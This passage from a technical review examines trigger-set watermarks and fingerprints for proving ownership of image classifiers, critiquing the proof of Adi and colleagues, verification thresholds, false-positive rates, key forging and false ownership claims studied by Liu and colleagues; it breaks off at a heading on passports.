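In this proof, a thief must change more answers to remove the mark than to defeat the verifier. Adi and colleagues say persistency covers algorithms whose output is "(1 − ε) accurate" on the backdoor. In the proof, they take this to mean that the new model classifies at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the triggers correctly. With 100 triggers and $\varepsilon=6.19\%$, the thief would have to restore the correct label on 94. But Verify rejects as soon as seven answers differ from the assigned labels. A thief who changed 50 answers would therefore win the unremovability game, but persistency would not apply to the attack. Abstract triggers have no correct label to restore, so on this reading persistency does not cover them at all.

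Persistency could instead cover every algorithm that changes more than an $\varepsilon$ share of the trigger answers. The proof would then work, but it would need a stronger assumption about backdoors, which would be harder to defend. The quick removal attack that Lukas and colleagues found is evidence against that assumption. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives further reason to doubt it, because each of the eleven trigger-set schemes it covers failed against at least two of six existing attacks.

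### A random key on a fixed model

One half of the rejection condition concerns a model fixed before the owner draws a key. If KeyGen draws the labels uniformly at random, the construction meets this half without any assumption about how networks classify abstract images. Whatever class a ten-class network assigns to an abstract image, the key's label matches it with probability 1/10. A network that classified every image as "cat" would match about ten of 100 labels, and its chance of matching 94 is below $10^{-80}$.

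The definition of a strong backdoor, however, doesn't require random labels. A version of SampleBackdoor that labelled every trigger "cat" could satisfy the definition, and the verifier would then accept a network that always outputs "cat". The theorem therefore needs random labels as an additional assumption. Adi and colleagues met this assumption in their experiments by drawing a class at random for each image.

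### A claimant who picks the triggers

The other half of the rejection condition lets the claimant choose the key. The first step in the proof of non-trivial ownership is sound. The claimant commits to a trigger set $\tilde T$ before the model exists, and this set will almost certainly not overlap with the owner's, even though the claimant chose it. If some image appeared in one random trigger set in ten, two random sets would both contain it one time in 100. The overlap requirement forbids this, so no single image is likely enough to be worth guessing.

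Adi and colleagues then divide $\tilde T$ into $n_1$ natural inputs and $n_2$ inputs with no true label. On a natural input, the assigned label must be wrong, so the model can match it only by making a mistake. Since the model misclassifies at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of natural inputs, they conclude that it matches at most $\varepsilon n_1$ of the claimant's labels.

This conclusion does not follow, because $\varepsilon$ is an average over all natural inputs and the claimant chooses which ones to use. The marked CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 619 of the 10,000 test photographs. The claimant can label any 100 of the misclassified photographs with the network's own wrong answers, and the network will match this trigger set perfectly, although its error rate is still 6.19%.

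The claimant has to choose inputs before seeing the network, but can first train other networks and look for mistakes they share. Suppose every network misclassifies the same 1% of natural inputs in the same way. The networks can still all be 94% accurate, but a claimant who commits to 100 of those inputs wins every time. Liu and colleagues create shared mistakes by altering photographs until their own model misclassifies them, because independent models often make the same error on the altered photographs.

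The proof still fails under a stricter reading of $\varepsilon$-accuracy. Adi and colleagues take the probability over the training run, which could mean that for each natural input, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of training runs produce a model that gets it wrong. The expected number of matches is then at most $\varepsilon n_1$ for any set chosen in advance, but a few runs could still produce many matches. If 6% of training runs gave the claimant's label on all 100 inputs and the rest gave it on none, the average would be six matches. The claimant would then win 6% of the time, while the definition allows only a negligible chance of winning.

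The same problem affects the $n_2$ inputs with no true label. Suppose each training run picks one of ten classes at random and assigns it to every meaningless image. For each image, every class then has probability $1/10$, as Adi and colleagues assume. A claimant who labels 100 abstract images "cat" would still win one time in ten. The proof needs the model's labels for different triggers to be independent, or nearly so, and the assumption does not guarantee this.

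### How networks label meaningless images

Real networks behave more like this example than like independent random guessing. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, gave 100 images of random noise to four CIFAR-10 networks. Three of the networks classified 100, 95 and 77 of the images as cats, and the fourth classified all of them as birds. A claimant who had committed to these images with the label "cat" would have passed the third check, which allows six errors, on two of the four networks.

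In *What do CNN neurons learn* (Dai, 2020), a CIFAR-10 network classified nearly all random noise as "bird", although Dai had expected images from outside the training classes to spread randomly over the labels. Networks retrained from new random weights did the same, as did other architectures. *ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample, feeding ten million random inputs to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the type of network Adi and colleagues used. One class received 99.62% of the inputs and five classes received none. On CIFAR-100, the most common class received 94.33%, and 49 of the 100 classes received none.

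The pattern may be fairly general. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found, across eight datasets, that predictions tend to drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The paper suggests that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed biases determine the output. Dai had considered a simpler version, involving only the final layer's biases, and rejected it because "bird" did not have the highest bias.

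Unlike random noise, abstract images have shapes and colours, but a claimant can also find structured images that networks label predictably. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved patterns that people could not recognise but that a network classified with high confidence. Some of these patterns also fooled a second network with at least 99.99% confidence, in tests that included networks with different starting weights and different architectures. Others worked only on the network used to evolve them.

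In the original experiment, the unmarked CIFAR-10 network matched only 7% of the trigger labels. This result does not support the random-label assumption, because the labels in the key are random and the figure would be about as low if the network had classified every image as "cat".

A possible repair is to limit the claimant's choice of triggers and labels. Choi and colleagues generate each trigger by hashing the one before it, starting from a secret seed, and take the labels from the owner's digital signature. A claimant can't change one trigger without changing every later one. Since these triggers look like noise, a network may well give them all the same class, so the labels have to be varied. If the signature yields ten labels of each class, a network that always outputs "cat" matches only ten of the 100 labels.

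### What the judge must know

In Verify, the judge also needs the ground truth $f$ to check that the assigned labels are wrong, and Adi and colleagues acknowledge that this takes human help. Whoever does the checking must see the triggers, which complicates any attempt to prove ownership without revealing the key.

The check is strict enough to reject honest owners. Any label counts as wrong for an abstract image because the image has no true label, but a judge may still see one of the classes in it. Suppose the judge thinks that five of the 100 images each resemble one of the ten classes. If the owner drew the labels at random, there is a 41% chance that at least one of those five has the label the judge sees. Verify then outputs 0, even if the suspect model matches every trigger. Liu and colleagues use a more lenient rule that counts a trigger as a match only if the model gives the assigned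 label and that label is wrong. Under this rule, one disputed image removes one match instead of defeating the whole claim.

The judge must also know when the claimant published the commitments, because Verify does not check dates. A key fitted to the suspect model's recorded answers would pass all three checks. The claimant could even build one from ordinary photographs, and would need about 1,600 of them to collect 100 mistakes from a network with a 6.19% error rate.

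Adi and colleagues recommend publishing vk on a time-stamped bulletin board before anyone runs Verify. That deadline is too late, because a claimant could fit a key to the suspect model and publish it before going to the judge. In the non-trivial ownership game, the adversary chooses the key before the model exists, so the proof can only apply if the commitment is older than the suspect model. An innocent developer who never published a commitment would need other evidence of the model's age, such as a dated release.

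### The experiments

Adi and colleagues ran experiments on three collections of photographs. Every marked network matched all its trigger labels, whether they marked it from the start of training ("from scratch") or after ordinary training ("pre-trained").

| Dataset | Test accuracy, unmarked | Test accuracy, marked from scratch | Test accuracy, pre-trained then marked | Trigger labels matched, unmarked |
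|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | 93.65% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | 73.62% | 1.0% |
| ImageNet | 66.64% | 66.51% | Not reported | 0.0% |

The mark changed test accuracy by less than half a percentage point in every case.

The fine-tuning tests described earlier used four procedures, which updated either the last layer or the whole network, and either kept the last layer's weights or first reset them to random values. Marks embedded while training from scratch survived all four. The sharp loss in the pre-trained CIFAR-100 network came from resetting the last layer and then updating every layer.

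These attacks were fairly gentle. Adi and colleagues fine-tuned at the last learning rate they had used in training, which was 0.001 according to their schedule. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. *SEW* reports tests at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and notes that higher rates remove marks more effectively but also reduce the model's accuracy. The results of Adi and colleagues therefore do not show how well their mark would withstand a harsher attack by a thief willing to lose some accuracy.

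The choice of labels also affects how long a mark lasts. Ngo and colleagues compared trigger sets in which every image had the label "airplane" with sets that used several labels. In most cases, the single-label marks survived fine-tuning better, perhaps because the network had less to memorise. But if an unrelated network classifies most unfamiliar images as "airplane", it will match a single-label key by accident. Varied random labels protect innocent developers from such matches, but the marks tend to be less durable.

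Adi and colleagues also tested ownership piracy, in which a thief adds a second mark to a stolen network. They took networks trained from scratch with the original mark and trained in a new set of 100 triggers, using as many epochs as for the original set. After fine-tuning, the networks still reproduced the original labels, but their accuracy on the new ones fell sharply. This suggests that a mark added later is easier to remove.

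Retraining the networks on a different set of photographs weakened the mark more. Trigger accuracy fell to 72% for a CIFAR-10 network and 62% for a CIFAR-100 network after retraining on STL-10, another collection of labelled images. It fell to 24% for an ImageNet network retrained on CIFAR-10.

Retraining for a new task usually replaces the output layer, and the new classes may not include the trigger labels. The researchers therefore saved the original output layer and reattached it for the test. A judge would need the suspect's weights to do the same, so verification would no longer be black-box. A dishonest claimant with those weights could also fit an output layer that makes an unrelated network pass. In a standard ResNet-18, the output layer takes 512 numbers per image, which is usually enough to produce any desired labels on 100 images. The owner should therefore commit to the output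 layer along with the triggers, which the published construction does not require.

Adi and colleagues regard the retrained networks as still clearly marked, but their Verify algorithm would reject all three if $\varepsilon$ is each original network's test error. It would require 94 matches out of 100 for the CIFAR-10 network, 74 for the CIFAR-100 network and 67 for the ImageNet network. The unmarked networks matched only 7%, 1% and 0%, so even the weakest of the three results is far above what chance would explain. Verify rejects these copies because its tolerance for trigger errors depends on the network's error on ordinary photographs, which doesn't indicate how often an unrelated model would match.

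## How is the decision threshold set, and what error rate follows?

To set a threshold based on chance, the judge works out how many matches an unrelated model could reach by luck and requires more than that. This threshold would accept the three networks retrained on other photographs, which Adi and colleagues' verifier rejects.

If the owner draws the trigger labels independently and uniformly from $|L|$ classes, an unrelated model matches each one with probability $p=1/|L|$. The number of matches $X$ among $N$ triggers then has a binomial distribution, so the false positive rate at a threshold of $k$ matches is

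$$\Pr[X\geq k]=\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}p^i(1-p)^{N-i}.$$

The same formula applies to a random multi-bit message, with $p=1/2$.

| Matches required out of 100 | Trigger labels, ten classes | Message bits |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.12 | above 0.9999 |
| 18 | 0.010 | above 0.9999 |
| 30 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | above 0.9999 |
| 50 | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.54 |
| 60 | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.028 |
| 76 | 7 × 10⁻⁵⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 90 | 6 × 10⁻⁷⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

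A message needs a much higher threshold than a trigger set, because an unrelated model gets half the bits right. The threshold for a trigger set falls as the number of classes rises. To keep the false positive rate below $10^{-8}$, a judge must require 31 matches in 100 for ten classes, 11 for a hundred classes and six for a thousand. The three retrained networks, with 72, 62 and 24 matches, are well above these figures.

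Suppose fine-tuning has weakened a trigger-set mark until the stolen copy gives each assigned label independently with probability one half. The message-bit column then gives the probability that a judge accepts the mark. A judge who requires 30 matches will fail to detect this copy about once in 60,000 cases, while one who requires 60 will detect it only 2.8% of the time. A tolerance of 6.19% requires 94 matches, which makes acceptance practically impossible. For ten classes, a threshold near 30 therefore gives very low false-positive and false-negative rates, even for a mark this weak.

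### How many triggers are enough?

Adi and colleagues start from the tolerated error $\varepsilon$ and ask how large the trigger set must be. It cannot be arbitrarily large, because the model's accuracy would drop. For the lower limit, they want an unrelated model to match at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels with probability at most $2^{-n}$. They cite Hoeffding's inequality and print

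$$|T|>\frac{n\ln2}{\frac1{|L|}+\varepsilon-1}.$$

The denominator is negative whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $1-1/|L|$, as it is in every useful setting. With $n=40$, ten classes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives a lower bound of −35 triggers, which even an empty set satisfies. The version Adi and colleagues published in the USENIX Security proceedings contains the same formula.

The correct bound takes a few lines. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average $\bar X$ of $|T|$ independent variables between 0 and 1 rarely exceeds its expected value by much:

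$$\Pr[\bar X\geq p+t]\leq e^{-2t^2|T|}.$$

Here $\bar X$ is the share of matching labels and $p=1/|L|$. The verifier accepts if $\bar X\geq1-\varepsilon$, so the gap is $t=1-\varepsilon-1/|L|$. Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $2^{-n}$ gives

$$|T|\geq\frac{n\ln2}{2\left(1-\varepsilon-\frac1{|L|}\right)^2}.$$

In the example, $t=0.8$ and the bound is $27.7/1.28$, or 22 triggers after rounding up.

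Reversing the sign of the printed denominator would not fix the formula, because the square and the factor of 2 are also missing. With only the sign reversed, the formula would give 35 triggers in the example, which is more than enough. But for a two-class model with $\varepsilon=0.3$, it would give 139, while the Hoeffding bound gives 347. With 139 triggers, an unrelated model would pass about once in a million trials instead of once in a trillion.

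Hoeffding's inequality is convenient but overestimates the number of triggers needed. With 22 triggers and at most two errors, the exact binomial probability is about $2\times10^{-18}$, far below the target of $2^{-40}$, or about $10^{-12}$. Fifteen triggers with one error allowed would meet the target. But the definition of a strong backdoor already requires at least $n$ triggers, which is 40 here. Hoeffding's bound exceeds this minimum only when the gap $t$ is below about 0.59, as it always is with two classes. For example, a two-class model with $\varepsilon=0.1$ needs 87 triggers.

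### What each tolerated error costs

In DAWN, the thief trains the mark into the copy, so the owner cannot ensure that the copy has learned every trigger. Szyller and colleagues therefore let the verifier tolerate an error rate $e$, and they use the binomial formula to calculate how often an unrelated model would pass. The tolerance must be larger than the stolen copy's error rate on the triggers, or the verifier will miss the theft. It must also be smaller than the error rate of random guessing, $(|L|-1)/|L|$, which is 0.9 for ten classes. The paper prints this upper limit with the sign reversed.

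More triggers allow a higher tolerance. For a ten-class model, 50 triggers with half the answers allowed to be wrong give a false positive rate of about $10^{-12}$. For 256 classes, Szyller and colleagues propose 70 triggers and $e=0.8$, so that 14 matches are enough. They state that the false positive rate is below $2^{-64}$, or about $5\times10^{-20}$, which agrees with the $3\times10^{-20}$ given by the binomial formula.

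Each trigger is also a wrong answer to a client who may be honest, so the owner wants few of them. If 0.5% of queries are triggers, a thief who sends 5,000 queries receives about 25. To keep the false positive rate below $2^{-64}$ with ten classes, the judge must require 23 of those 25 to match. A thief who sends 50,000 queries receives about 250 triggers, of which only 78 must match. The tolerated error rises from 8% to 69%, so DAWN gives the weakest protection against thieves who need few queries.

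These figures assume that an unrelated model matches each wrong label with probability $1/|L|$, which Szyller and colleagues adopt "for simplicity". DAWN's triggers are the client's own queries, often ordinary photographs, and an accurate unrelated model will usually label them correctly, so matches are rarer than the formula predicts. But DAWN produces its wrong answers by shuffling the model's class scores, and the shuffle can be limited to the highest-scoring classes. A photograph of a wolf might then get the label "husky", a mistake other models also make, which makes a match more likely.

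In the 256-class example, suppose an unrelated model makes the same mistake on 5% of the triggers, instead of the 0.4% expected from random guessing. If the matches are independent, it matches at least 14 of the 70 triggers about once in 120,000 trials. That may still be acceptable, but it is far above $2^{-64}$. Shuffling all the scores would reduce this risk, but a thief might spot the stranger answers more easily.

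### Measuring the threshold on unmarked models

An owner who cannot calculate the chance of a match has to measure it. *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (Namba and Sakuma, 2019) marks a network with training photographs whose labels have been changed. The verifier accepts when the share of matches exceeds a threshold "close to 1". The paper does not derive this threshold from an error rate, but reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a marked model scores higher than an unmarked one. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separated all the marked models from the unmarked ones in the experiment.

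Without an attack, every tested method had an AUC of 1 except frontier stitching, because unmarked models sometimes gave the correct labels for its adversarial examples. But each AUC is based on only 30 random draws of 5, 10 or 20 triggers, scored on one marked and one unmarked model. Even if 30 trials were fully independent and produced no false positives, the true false-positive rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Repeated draws on one unmarked model also do not measure how much unmarked models differ from one another.

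Lukas and colleagues varied both the key and the model. For each scheme, they tested 100 random keys of length 100 on 30 unmarked networks for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They fitted a normal curve to the number of matches and set the threshold so that 5% of the curve's area lies above it. The last column below shows the threshold a normal curve would give if the matches were random and independent.

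| Scheme | Measured threshold, CIFAR-10 | Measured threshold, ImageNet | Threshold for independent matches, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues' trigger set | 0.1504 | 0.0066 | 0.149 / 0.006 |
| Uchida and colleagues' bit string | 0.5798 | 0.5817 | 0.582 / 0.582 |
| Blackmarks | 0.6225 | 0.8073 | 0.582 / 0.582 |
| Frontier stitching | 0.5330 | 0.7164 | Not applicable |
| Noise | 0.4867 | 0.0229 | 0.149 / 0.006 |

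The first two schemes use random keys, and their measured thresholds agree closely with the calculation, which is good evidence that the binomial model works for them. Blackmarks, which hides bits in a model's responses to adversarial examples, and frontier stitching both build their keys from the trained model. An unrelated network can match these keys far more often than the owner might expect. Lukas and colleagues note that training against adversarial examples raises an unrelated model's match with a frontier-stitching key, so a threshold measured on ordinary networks may be too low for one trained this way.

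The 5% level is adequate for comparing schemes but not for accusing anyone, since one in twenty innocent developers would be wrongly accused. It also makes watermarks harder to remove in experiments, because an attacker has to erase more of the mark to get below a low threshold. The finding that none of the eleven schemes resisted every attack would therefore also hold at a stricter threshold.

Another problem is that the normal curve is inaccurate when matches are rare. On ImageNet, an unmarked model should match an average of 0.1 labels in 100. The measured threshold of 0.0066 equals 0.66 matches in 100, so a single match is enough for acceptance. The binomial probability of an unmarked model reaching that is 9.5%, not the intended 5%. The error grows at stricter levels. For two or more matches, the normal curve gives a probability of about $10^{-9}$, but the binomial probability is one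 in 216. When the labels are random, it is better to use the binomial formula directly.

Schemes without a random key have no such formula. An owner who relied only on counting false matches would need to test about three million independent, unrelated models and find no matches to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below one in a million.

### Triggers that match together

The high threshold for Noise has a different cause. This scheme adds a secret pattern of random noise to photographs and gives them all the same randomly chosen label. With ten classes, an unrelated network that puts all the noisy pictures in one class has a one in ten chance of matching every trigger, and otherwise matches none. Raising the threshold from 50 matches to 100 or adding more triggers would not change that probability.

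Partial dependence also matters. If each match has probability $p$ and any two matches have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

For 100 independent triggers and ten classes, the number of matches has a standard deviation of 3. A correlation of only 0.1 between triggers raises it to 9.9, which leaves the owner with the equivalent of about nine independent triggers. If the average is ten matches, the measured threshold for Noise on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 24.

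An owner can avoid this by drawing each trigger's label independently at random. The binomial calculation requires the labels to be independent, but not the network's answers.

### Fourteen matches in a hundred

Choi and colleagues, who designed ChainMarks, object that the method of Lukas and colleagues does not account for how unevenly each network classifies unfamiliar inputs, and that a few dozen models are too few to estimate very small probabilities. They instead measure how the network itself classifies random inputs, in two phases. The first is the test with ten million random inputs described earlier, which gives the share that falls in each class. In the second, they keep drawing inputs until one lands in a class not yet seen, and use the average number of inputs this takes to estimate the combined probability of the unseen classes. For CIFAR-100, it took an average of 11.5 million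 further inputs, which puts that probability at about $9\times10^{-8}$.

They use these shares to calculate how many of 100 labels a claimant with a random seed would match. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they conclude that 14 matches are enough to keep the chance of a false claim below one in ten million. Their table gives an even smaller chance for 14 or more matches, $2.45\times10^{-12}$. But if the labels are uniform and independent, the chance is 0.12, or about one in eight.

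The discrepancy arises because Choi and colleagues fix the average number of matches at $L/C$, the number of triggers divided by the number of classes. That is ten here, which is correct for every network only if each class appears exactly ten times among the labels. The network assigns 99.62% of random inputs to one class, so the number of matches is nearly always the number of labels in the key that name that class. If that number is always ten, the total hardly varies. The probabilities in their table fit a normal curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with 3 for the binomial.

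But nothing in the scheme makes the digits of the owner's signature appear equally often, so the labels may not either. If the digits behave like random ones, about one signature in eight contains at least 14 "cat" labels. A claimant with exactly 14 "cat" labels would pass about 95% of the time on this network, whatever seed they used, while a claimant with ten would almost never pass. The assumption behind the threshold therefore does not hold for the scheme as described.

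The stated limit of one in ten million could be made to hold if the owner used exactly ten labels of each class and let the signature determine only their order. To reach 14 matches, an unrelated network would then need at least four of them from classes that together receive 0.38% of random inputs. The chance of this is between four and eight in 100 million, depending on how those inputs are spread across the classes. This is within the limit but more than 10,000 times the figure in the table, because the normal curve is again inaccurate so far from the mean.

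The other remedy is to keep random labels and require 29 matches. The owner should be able to meet this threshold easily, since Choi and colleagues report that attacked CIFAR-10 models still matched 67% of the labels on average. They also report that, for every removal attack except transfer learning, the probability of getting the surviving matches by chance was between $6\times10^{-3}$ and $10^{-8}$. If those figures come from the same CIFAR-10 distribution, they correspond to only about 12 to 14 matches, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 67. With random labels, an unrelated model reaches 12 matches 30% of the time.

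ChainMarks also lets the owner reveal only the first 20 triggers, and accepts the claim if 14 of them match. This is far stricter than requiring 14 matches out of 100. Under uniform labels, an unrelated model passes about once in five billion trials.

### One key, many suspects

All these error rates are for a single test, but an owner looking for stolen copies may test every comparable model on the market. If each test has a false positive rate $\alpha$ and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation in $K$ tests is

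$$1-(1-\alpha)^K.$$

Testing 20 unrelated models at the 5% level produces a false accusation 64% of the time. The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable overall error by the number of tests. For a single ten-class model, a threshold of 18 matches out of 100 gives an error rate of about 1%. To keep the overall error at 1% across a million models, each test needs an error rate of at most $10^{-8}$, which requires 31 matches. In the Hoeffding bound, a million tests add 20 to $n$, so the earlier example needs 33 triggers instead of 22. A large search therefore requires relatively few additional matches or triggers, provided the owner accounts for it before choosing the threshold.

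The count should include every combination of key and model that could have led to an accusation. In DAWN, the owner registers a separate trigger set for each client and may publish updated versions of it as the client sends more queries. Szyller and colleagues treat a match with any one of these versions as sufficient. An owner with 10,000 clients and ten versions for each therefore has 100,000 chances to match a single suspect. If the probability of a false match is $2^{-64}$ per test, the expected number of false matches is negligible, but at 5% it is about 5,000.

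Dividing by the number of tests is valid even if the errors are not independent, which matters when the same key is used in every test. Suppose an owner tests a ChainMarks key with random labels on 100 unrelated networks that all classify noise as "cat", with a threshold of 14. If the errors were independent, at least one false match would be almost certain. Because the networks all assign noise to the same class, about seven in eight such keys match hardly any of the networks, and the rest match nearly all of them. A judge can detect a key that matches nearly all networks by testing it on a few models known to be unrelated.

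Namba and Sakuma test trigger sets as small as five because an owner who has to check many prediction services will want to send each one only a few queries. They do not adjust the threshold for the number of services. With ten classes and random labels, an unrelated model matches all five triggers once in 100,000 trials, so a search through 100,000 services would produce one false match on average.

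An owner can still screen the services with five triggers and then use the other 95 to test the few that pass. The judge should count only the matches among those 95, because every service in the second stage was selected for matching the first five.

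## What if the claimant chooses the key dishonestly?

A low error rate for random keys protects innocent developers only if the key really is random. A dishonest claimant can wait until a model exists and then construct a key that fits it. Researchers call this forging, or an ambiguity attack, because it can leave a judge with two people who both pass the test. Requiring a dated commitment to the key prevents this, but a claimant can still cheat by committing in advance to a key that many future models will match.

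### Forging a key for a finished model

Forging a key is easy in the bit-string scheme of Uchida and colleagues. For the marked toy layer with weights $(0.4, 0, 0.3)$, a forger who wants the message 100 can use the weights as the key's first row and their negatives as the other two rows. The sums are then 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, so the verifier reads 100 even though the forger never changed the layer.

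In the extended version of *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) forged keys for real networks. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted the key until the verifier extracted the message they wanted, which took about 50 seconds. For the trigger-set scheme of Adi and colleagues, they added faint noise to ordinary images until the network gave each image its randomly assigned label, which took about 100 seconds, or 5% of the original training time. Both kinds of forgery passed verification with a perfect score, and neither required the training data.

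A thief can also commit piracy by training a second mark into the model. In Adi and colleagues' test, this mark was weaker than the original after fine-tuning. Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test on four tasks and found the opposite. On three of them, the thief's mark still scored 82% on average after fine-tuning, while the owner's fell to 57%. A judge therefore cannot assume that the more durable mark is the older one.

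### What an early date settles

A forger has to see the model before making the key. If the owner commits to the key and the model before releasing anything, the forger's commitment will always come later, and the judge can rule for whoever committed first. Liu and colleagues conclude that timestamps make forging and piracy ineffective.

This rule depends on the owner registering first. Li, Wenger and colleagues point out that an attacker who registers a mark before the true owner would win. Registration was also rare in practice. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp.

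Some researchers would settle disputes without dated evidence by asking for earlier versions of the model. In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), the owner is whoever can produce both the unmarked original and a version with only one mark. A pirate who starts from the owner's marked model can't easily do this, because every version they produce still contains the owner's mark. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* relies on the same argument.

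The argument works against piracy but not necessarily against forging. In the toy example, the owner's original weights were $(0.5, -0.2, 0.1)$. The forged key gives sums of 0.23, −0.23 and −0.23 on these weights, so extracting with it also gives the bits 100 from the original model. The owner can produce the unmarked model, but the forger can reply that it already carried the forger's mark.

### A key that fits models not yet trained

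Liu and colleagues study the harder fraud, in which the claimant commits before the victim's model exists and knows nothing about it. The date rule then favors the fraudster because the fraudster's commitment is older.

They first define a general format for ownership claims. A claim contains trigger inputs, their labels, any auxiliary information, and a timestamped commitment that also covers the claimant's identity and model. The judge checks that both the claimant's model and the suspect model match the triggers, and that the commitment is valid and older than any commitment by the suspect. Eleven published watermarking schemes and five fingerprinting schemes fit this format, though only DAWN had explicitly required a timestamp. Watermarks in the weights do not fit because their verifiers do not run the model on trigger inputs.

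A dishonest claimant can pass all four checks without any theft having occurred, because separately trained models share mistakes. The same weakness undermined the proof by Adi and colleagues. The claimant alters images until several of their own models give the same wrong answers, then commits to the images and those answers.

Whether a claim succeeds depends on the decision threshold, which the judge must set before receiving any claims. Liu and colleagues compare three rules:

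- The independent rule uses the highest match rate among models trained separately. It catches most thefts but makes false claims easy.
- The extracted rule uses the lowest match rate among copies derived from the owner's model. It makes false claims hard, but a thief who weakens the mark a little more will escape.
- The mixed rule averages the match rates of both groups. Liu and colleagues consider it the most sensible in practice.

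They tested six schemes with 100 triggers each: DAWN; the trigger set of Adi and colleagues; EWE, which trains a network to represent triggers and ordinary images similarly; a "blind" watermark, which hides its pattern in normal-looking photographs; a fingerprint made of adversarial examples; and dataset inference, which tests whether the suspect trained on the claimant's data.

For CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the claimant's and the victim's models had different architectures and shared no training images. The third target was Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service. For Rekognition, the researchers used a model trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, without knowing the service's architecture or training data.

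Each table cell gives the false claim's match rate, followed by the mixed and extracted thresholds in brackets. All figures are percentages. For dataset inference, they are normalised effect sizes instead of match rates.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues' trigger set | 94.3 (29.0, 48.0) | 72.6 (23.5, 32.0) | 68.4 (42.4, 59.0) |
| EWE | 69.3 (32.9, 64.0) | 87.6 (37.5, 63.0) | 68.0 (2.9, 2.0) |
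| Blind watermark | 94.3 (61.5, 100) | 72.6 (65.0, 100) | 68.4 (55.5, 56.0) |
| DAWN | 69.3 (38.5, 76.0) | 87.6 (42.5, 82.0) | 68.0 (26.0, 45.0) |
| Adversarial fingerprint | 94.3 (57.5, 87.0) | 72.6 (30.0, 46.0) | 68.4 (28.5, 36.0) |
| Dataset inference | 100 (81.4, 72.8) | 100 (69.6, 62.6) | 99.9 (14.1, 8.2) |

Every false claim beat the mixed threshold, and the claimant did not need a good model. On CIFAR-10, a claimant's model with 75.0% accuracy beat all six mixed thresholds against a victim's model with 86.3% accuracy.

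At the extracted threshold, Liu and colleagues name one exception, the blind watermark. It resisted false claims on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where its threshold was 100%, but not against Amazon's service, where the threshold was 56%. Their table shows another exception on CIFAR-10, where the claim against DAWN reached 69.3%, short of the 76% it needed. That claim succeeded when the two models shared an architecture or training data.

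A threshold of 100% is no real defence, because a thief could escape detection by changing a single answer. Liu and colleagues also require the match rate to exceed the threshold, so, read literally, their rule would miss even an exact copy at 100%.

Calculating the threshold from chance, as in the previous section, would not have stopped the ten-class claims either. With random labels, an unrelated ten-class model reaches 72 matches out of 100 with probability about $3\times10^{-49}$. The formula gives the wrong answer here because the claimant chose the labels to fit.

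The Amazon result is less clear. The task has only two labels, so an unrelated model should match about half of a random key and would usually pass a 42.4% threshold without any fraud. Requiring 76 matches would reduce the chance of such a false match to about one in ten million, and would also have ruled out a claim with 68 matches.

The attack assumes that the claimant has data resembling the victim's training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore fail against models trained on rare or private data, but they did not test this.

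### What the remedies cost

A judge can train a few control models and run the claimant's key on them. Liu and colleagues suggest rejecting the key if the verifier accepts it on all the control models. This rule is too lenient because a key that passes on 90% of unrelated models would fail on at least one of ten controls about 65% of the time, and the judge would then let the claim proceed. Rejecting the key if it passes on any control would exclude such a key almost every time.

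Control models are expensive for large systems. A claimant who can bring many disputes could also learn enough about the controls to build a key that doesn't match them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of disputes or charging for each one. Controls also fail if the suspect model has no dated commitment, because the claimant can then fit the key to that model alone, and the controls will correctly test negative.

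Alternatively, the judge can generate the triggers. For a scheme like that of Adi and colleagues, the judge would draw random images and labels and give them to the owner before training. The claimant then chooses nothing, so the chance calculation applies again. But developers who want protection must involve the judge in every model, even those that nobody will ever dispute. For most fingerprints, the judge can wait until a dispute arises, because the triggers come from a finished model. Judge-generated triggers don't suit DAWN, whose triggers are customers' queries, or dataset inference, where the claimant can manipulate the training data beforehand.

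In DAWN, customers could sign their queries so that the owner cannot alter them later. A dishonest owner could still persuade a customer to submit altered images. Signing each query also takes a lot of computation, so customers would have to sign them in batches.

The judge might instead demand a cryptographic proof that the claimant followed the prescribed procedure. For a watermark, such a proof does not show that the claimant drew the trigger images honestly. For a fingerprint, the proof would also have to cover the model's training, which Liu and colleagues think would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

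Innocent developers can also protect themselves through adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify altered images correctly. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the false claim's match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, but the model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%. Training took between three and thirty times as long. The innocent developers alone bear the lost accuracy and the longer training. The false claim would still succeed under the trigger-set scheme, because 32.5% is above its mixed threshold of 29.0%, although Liu and colleagues describe the defence as effective. A claimant can also make larger alterations, but a judge may notice them.

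### Passports

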